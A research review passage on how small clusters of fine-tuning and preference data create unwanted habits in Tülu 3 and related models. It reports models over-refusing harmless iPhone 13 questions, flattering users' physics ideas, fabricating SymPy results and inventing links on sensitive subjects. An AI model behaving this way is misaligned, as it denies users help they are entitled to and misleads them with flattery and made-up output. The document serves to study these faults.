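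| Coding requests in formal language | About 1,700 uses of "elucidate" | Answers formal questions with code | Tracing only |
| One mathematics dataset | 6.8% of the mixture | Pretends to run a program when the prompt contains LaTeX | Edited prompts |
| Two-part mathematics problems | Over 100,000 examples (over 10%) | Ends with "I hope it is correct" | Retrained models |

One training example asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answer says that he did not. After training, Tülu 3 also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Even fewer examples may be enough when the subject is very specific. The training data contains several refusals to give technical details about the iPhone 13, and Tülu 3 refused a range of harmless questions about that phone.

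So few examples can matter because the size of the whole training set cancels out of the theory section's formula. For a given kind of prompt, w/(1−w) multiplied by R equals the number of persona examples with that kind of prompt divided by the number of ordinary examples with it. Suppose all 220 identity examples contain a question about who made a model, and only 50 other examples do. The odds of the persona are then 220 to 50, a probability of 81%, however many mathematics problems the set contains. This assumes that the model treats a question about another company's model as the same kind of question as one about itself, and Tülu 3's mistakes suggest that it sometimes did. The link is a well-supported correlation, but the team didn't show that it was causal, because they didn't retrain a model without the 220 examples.

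### Removing and balancing examples

The evidence is stronger for inventions, because Murray and colleagues trained new models on different numbers of questions about false inventions and correctly answered questions about true ones. Removing the false-invention examples reduced the fault, and so did adding the true ones. Every version still rejected more than 90% of false inventions, which was the intended behaviour.

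The 250 questions belong to CoCoNot, a set of about 11,000 prompts that teach a model to push back against users, and the rest of that set also contributed to the fault. When the team left the rest of CoCoNot out of the mixture and varied only the invention questions, the models denied true inventions less often. Training on the other prompts had apparently made the models readier to deny any invention, so a developer who counted only the invention examples would have missed part of the cause.

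To study the closing phrase, the team varied how many two-part problems ended with "I hope it is correct" and how many similar problems did not. In the original data, 93% of two-part prompts had the phrase. Models trained on data without the phrase never used it, which rules out pretraining as its source. In the other models, how often the phrase appeared depended on how many examples of each kind the data contained. Murray and colleagues conclude that the model learns a probability of using the phrase, as the theory section's ideal model would. A stock phrase is much simpler than a persona, but this experiment varies only style and not the quality of the answers.

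### Prompt formats that reduce accuracy

Tülu 3's training data also includes tasks in which the model extracts information from a passage. Their prompts use headings such as "Context:" and request a brief answer. Murray and colleagues put 1,500 logical reasoning questions into this layout without asking for brevity. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, and were often a single word with no working. Its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B's answers and accuracy barely changed, so the new layout had not simply made the questions harder.

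The LaTeX habit also lowered accuracy. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. About 65% of the first dataset's answers use SymPy, a Python library that Tülu 3 cannot run. When the team added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the model used SymPy 50% more often and made up the results, many of which were wrong. The habit persisted after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct mathematics answers.

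In both cases, the model still had the ability but did not use it because of the prompt format. Researchers who measure forgetting with a single prompt format could therefore mistake a learned response to that format for lost ability, or miss such a response.

Later preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some of these habits and weakened others, but rarely removed them. The team could not predict which habits would strengthen and which would weaken. Habits also appeared in the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3, which share the same supervised data, though they appeared most consistently in the smallest.

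### Preference clusters of about 0.1%

Some results from Bhalla and colleagues seem to conflict with the Tülu 3 cases. They tried to predict what a model would learn from the original Dolci preference pairs, without the planted goblins. They used sparse autoencoder features to compare the better and worse answers, then checked how the model's answers changed after preference training. Their predictions explained 90% of the variation in those changes for features compared across the whole dataset, and 58% for features tied to particular kinds of prompt.

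The team suggests that the second correlation was weaker because some groups of prompts are too rare to change behaviour noticeably. Many of these groups make up only about 0.1% of the data, which is still more than four times the share of Tülu 3's identity examples. But the team offers this explanation only in passing and didn't test how large a group has to be to have a noticeable effect.

Four habits tied to particular prompts increased after preference training. The model more often flattered users who proposed ideas in physics, wrote questionable fan fiction, named the benchmark that a test question came from, and invented links when asked about sensitive subjects.

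The team found it hard to undo these habits. The best methods reduced them on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the invented links. Even after the team filtered out the matching fan-fiction examples, preference training still made the model somewhat more likely to write such stories. The supervised data already contained a much larger cluster of these stories, and the team thinks other preference pairs may have encouraged fan fiction in general. A small cluster that closely matches a habit may therefore be only one source of that habit.

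### Why some small clusters matter more than others

Murray and colleagues searched for faults and then looked for their causes, so their examples are all cases in which a small dataset had an effect. They can't tell how many other groups of 200 examples had no effect. Bhalla and colleagues' correlations, by contrast, cover many groups, including ones with little effect. Quite possibly, most groups of this size do almost nothing and a few change the model a lot.

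One likely difference is how distinctive the prompts are. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "No" to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts, but never when the sum was in brackets. Tülu 3's false denials became less common after any earlier conversation, even one in which the assistant denied inventions. As in the controlled mixtures, the habits depend partly on a cue, which here seems to include the absence of any text before the question. Tests with long system prompts would therefore underestimate how often such faults appear without one.

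Another likely difference is whether the rest of the data contradicts the habit. Few training examples say who made other companies' models, so almost nothing contradicts the 220 that name Ai2, whereas many ordinary answers about science counteract flattery about physics. The invention experiment is the most direct evidence for this explanation, because adding correct answers to the same kind of question weakened the fault. But neither team kept the size of a cluster fixed while varying how distinctive its prompts were or how much other data contradicted it. The training stage also differs, since the Tülu 3 cases came from supervised examples and the 0.1% clusters from preference pairs.

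The variety of the training tasks may matter too. The Nerdy reward favoured goblins in most of the audited datasets, so training probably reinforced the habit on many kinds of task. If all of a persona's examples come from one kind of task, a model may learn to show the persona only on that kind of task. Researchers could test this by training some models on persona examples from a single task and others on the same number of examples from dozens of tasks.
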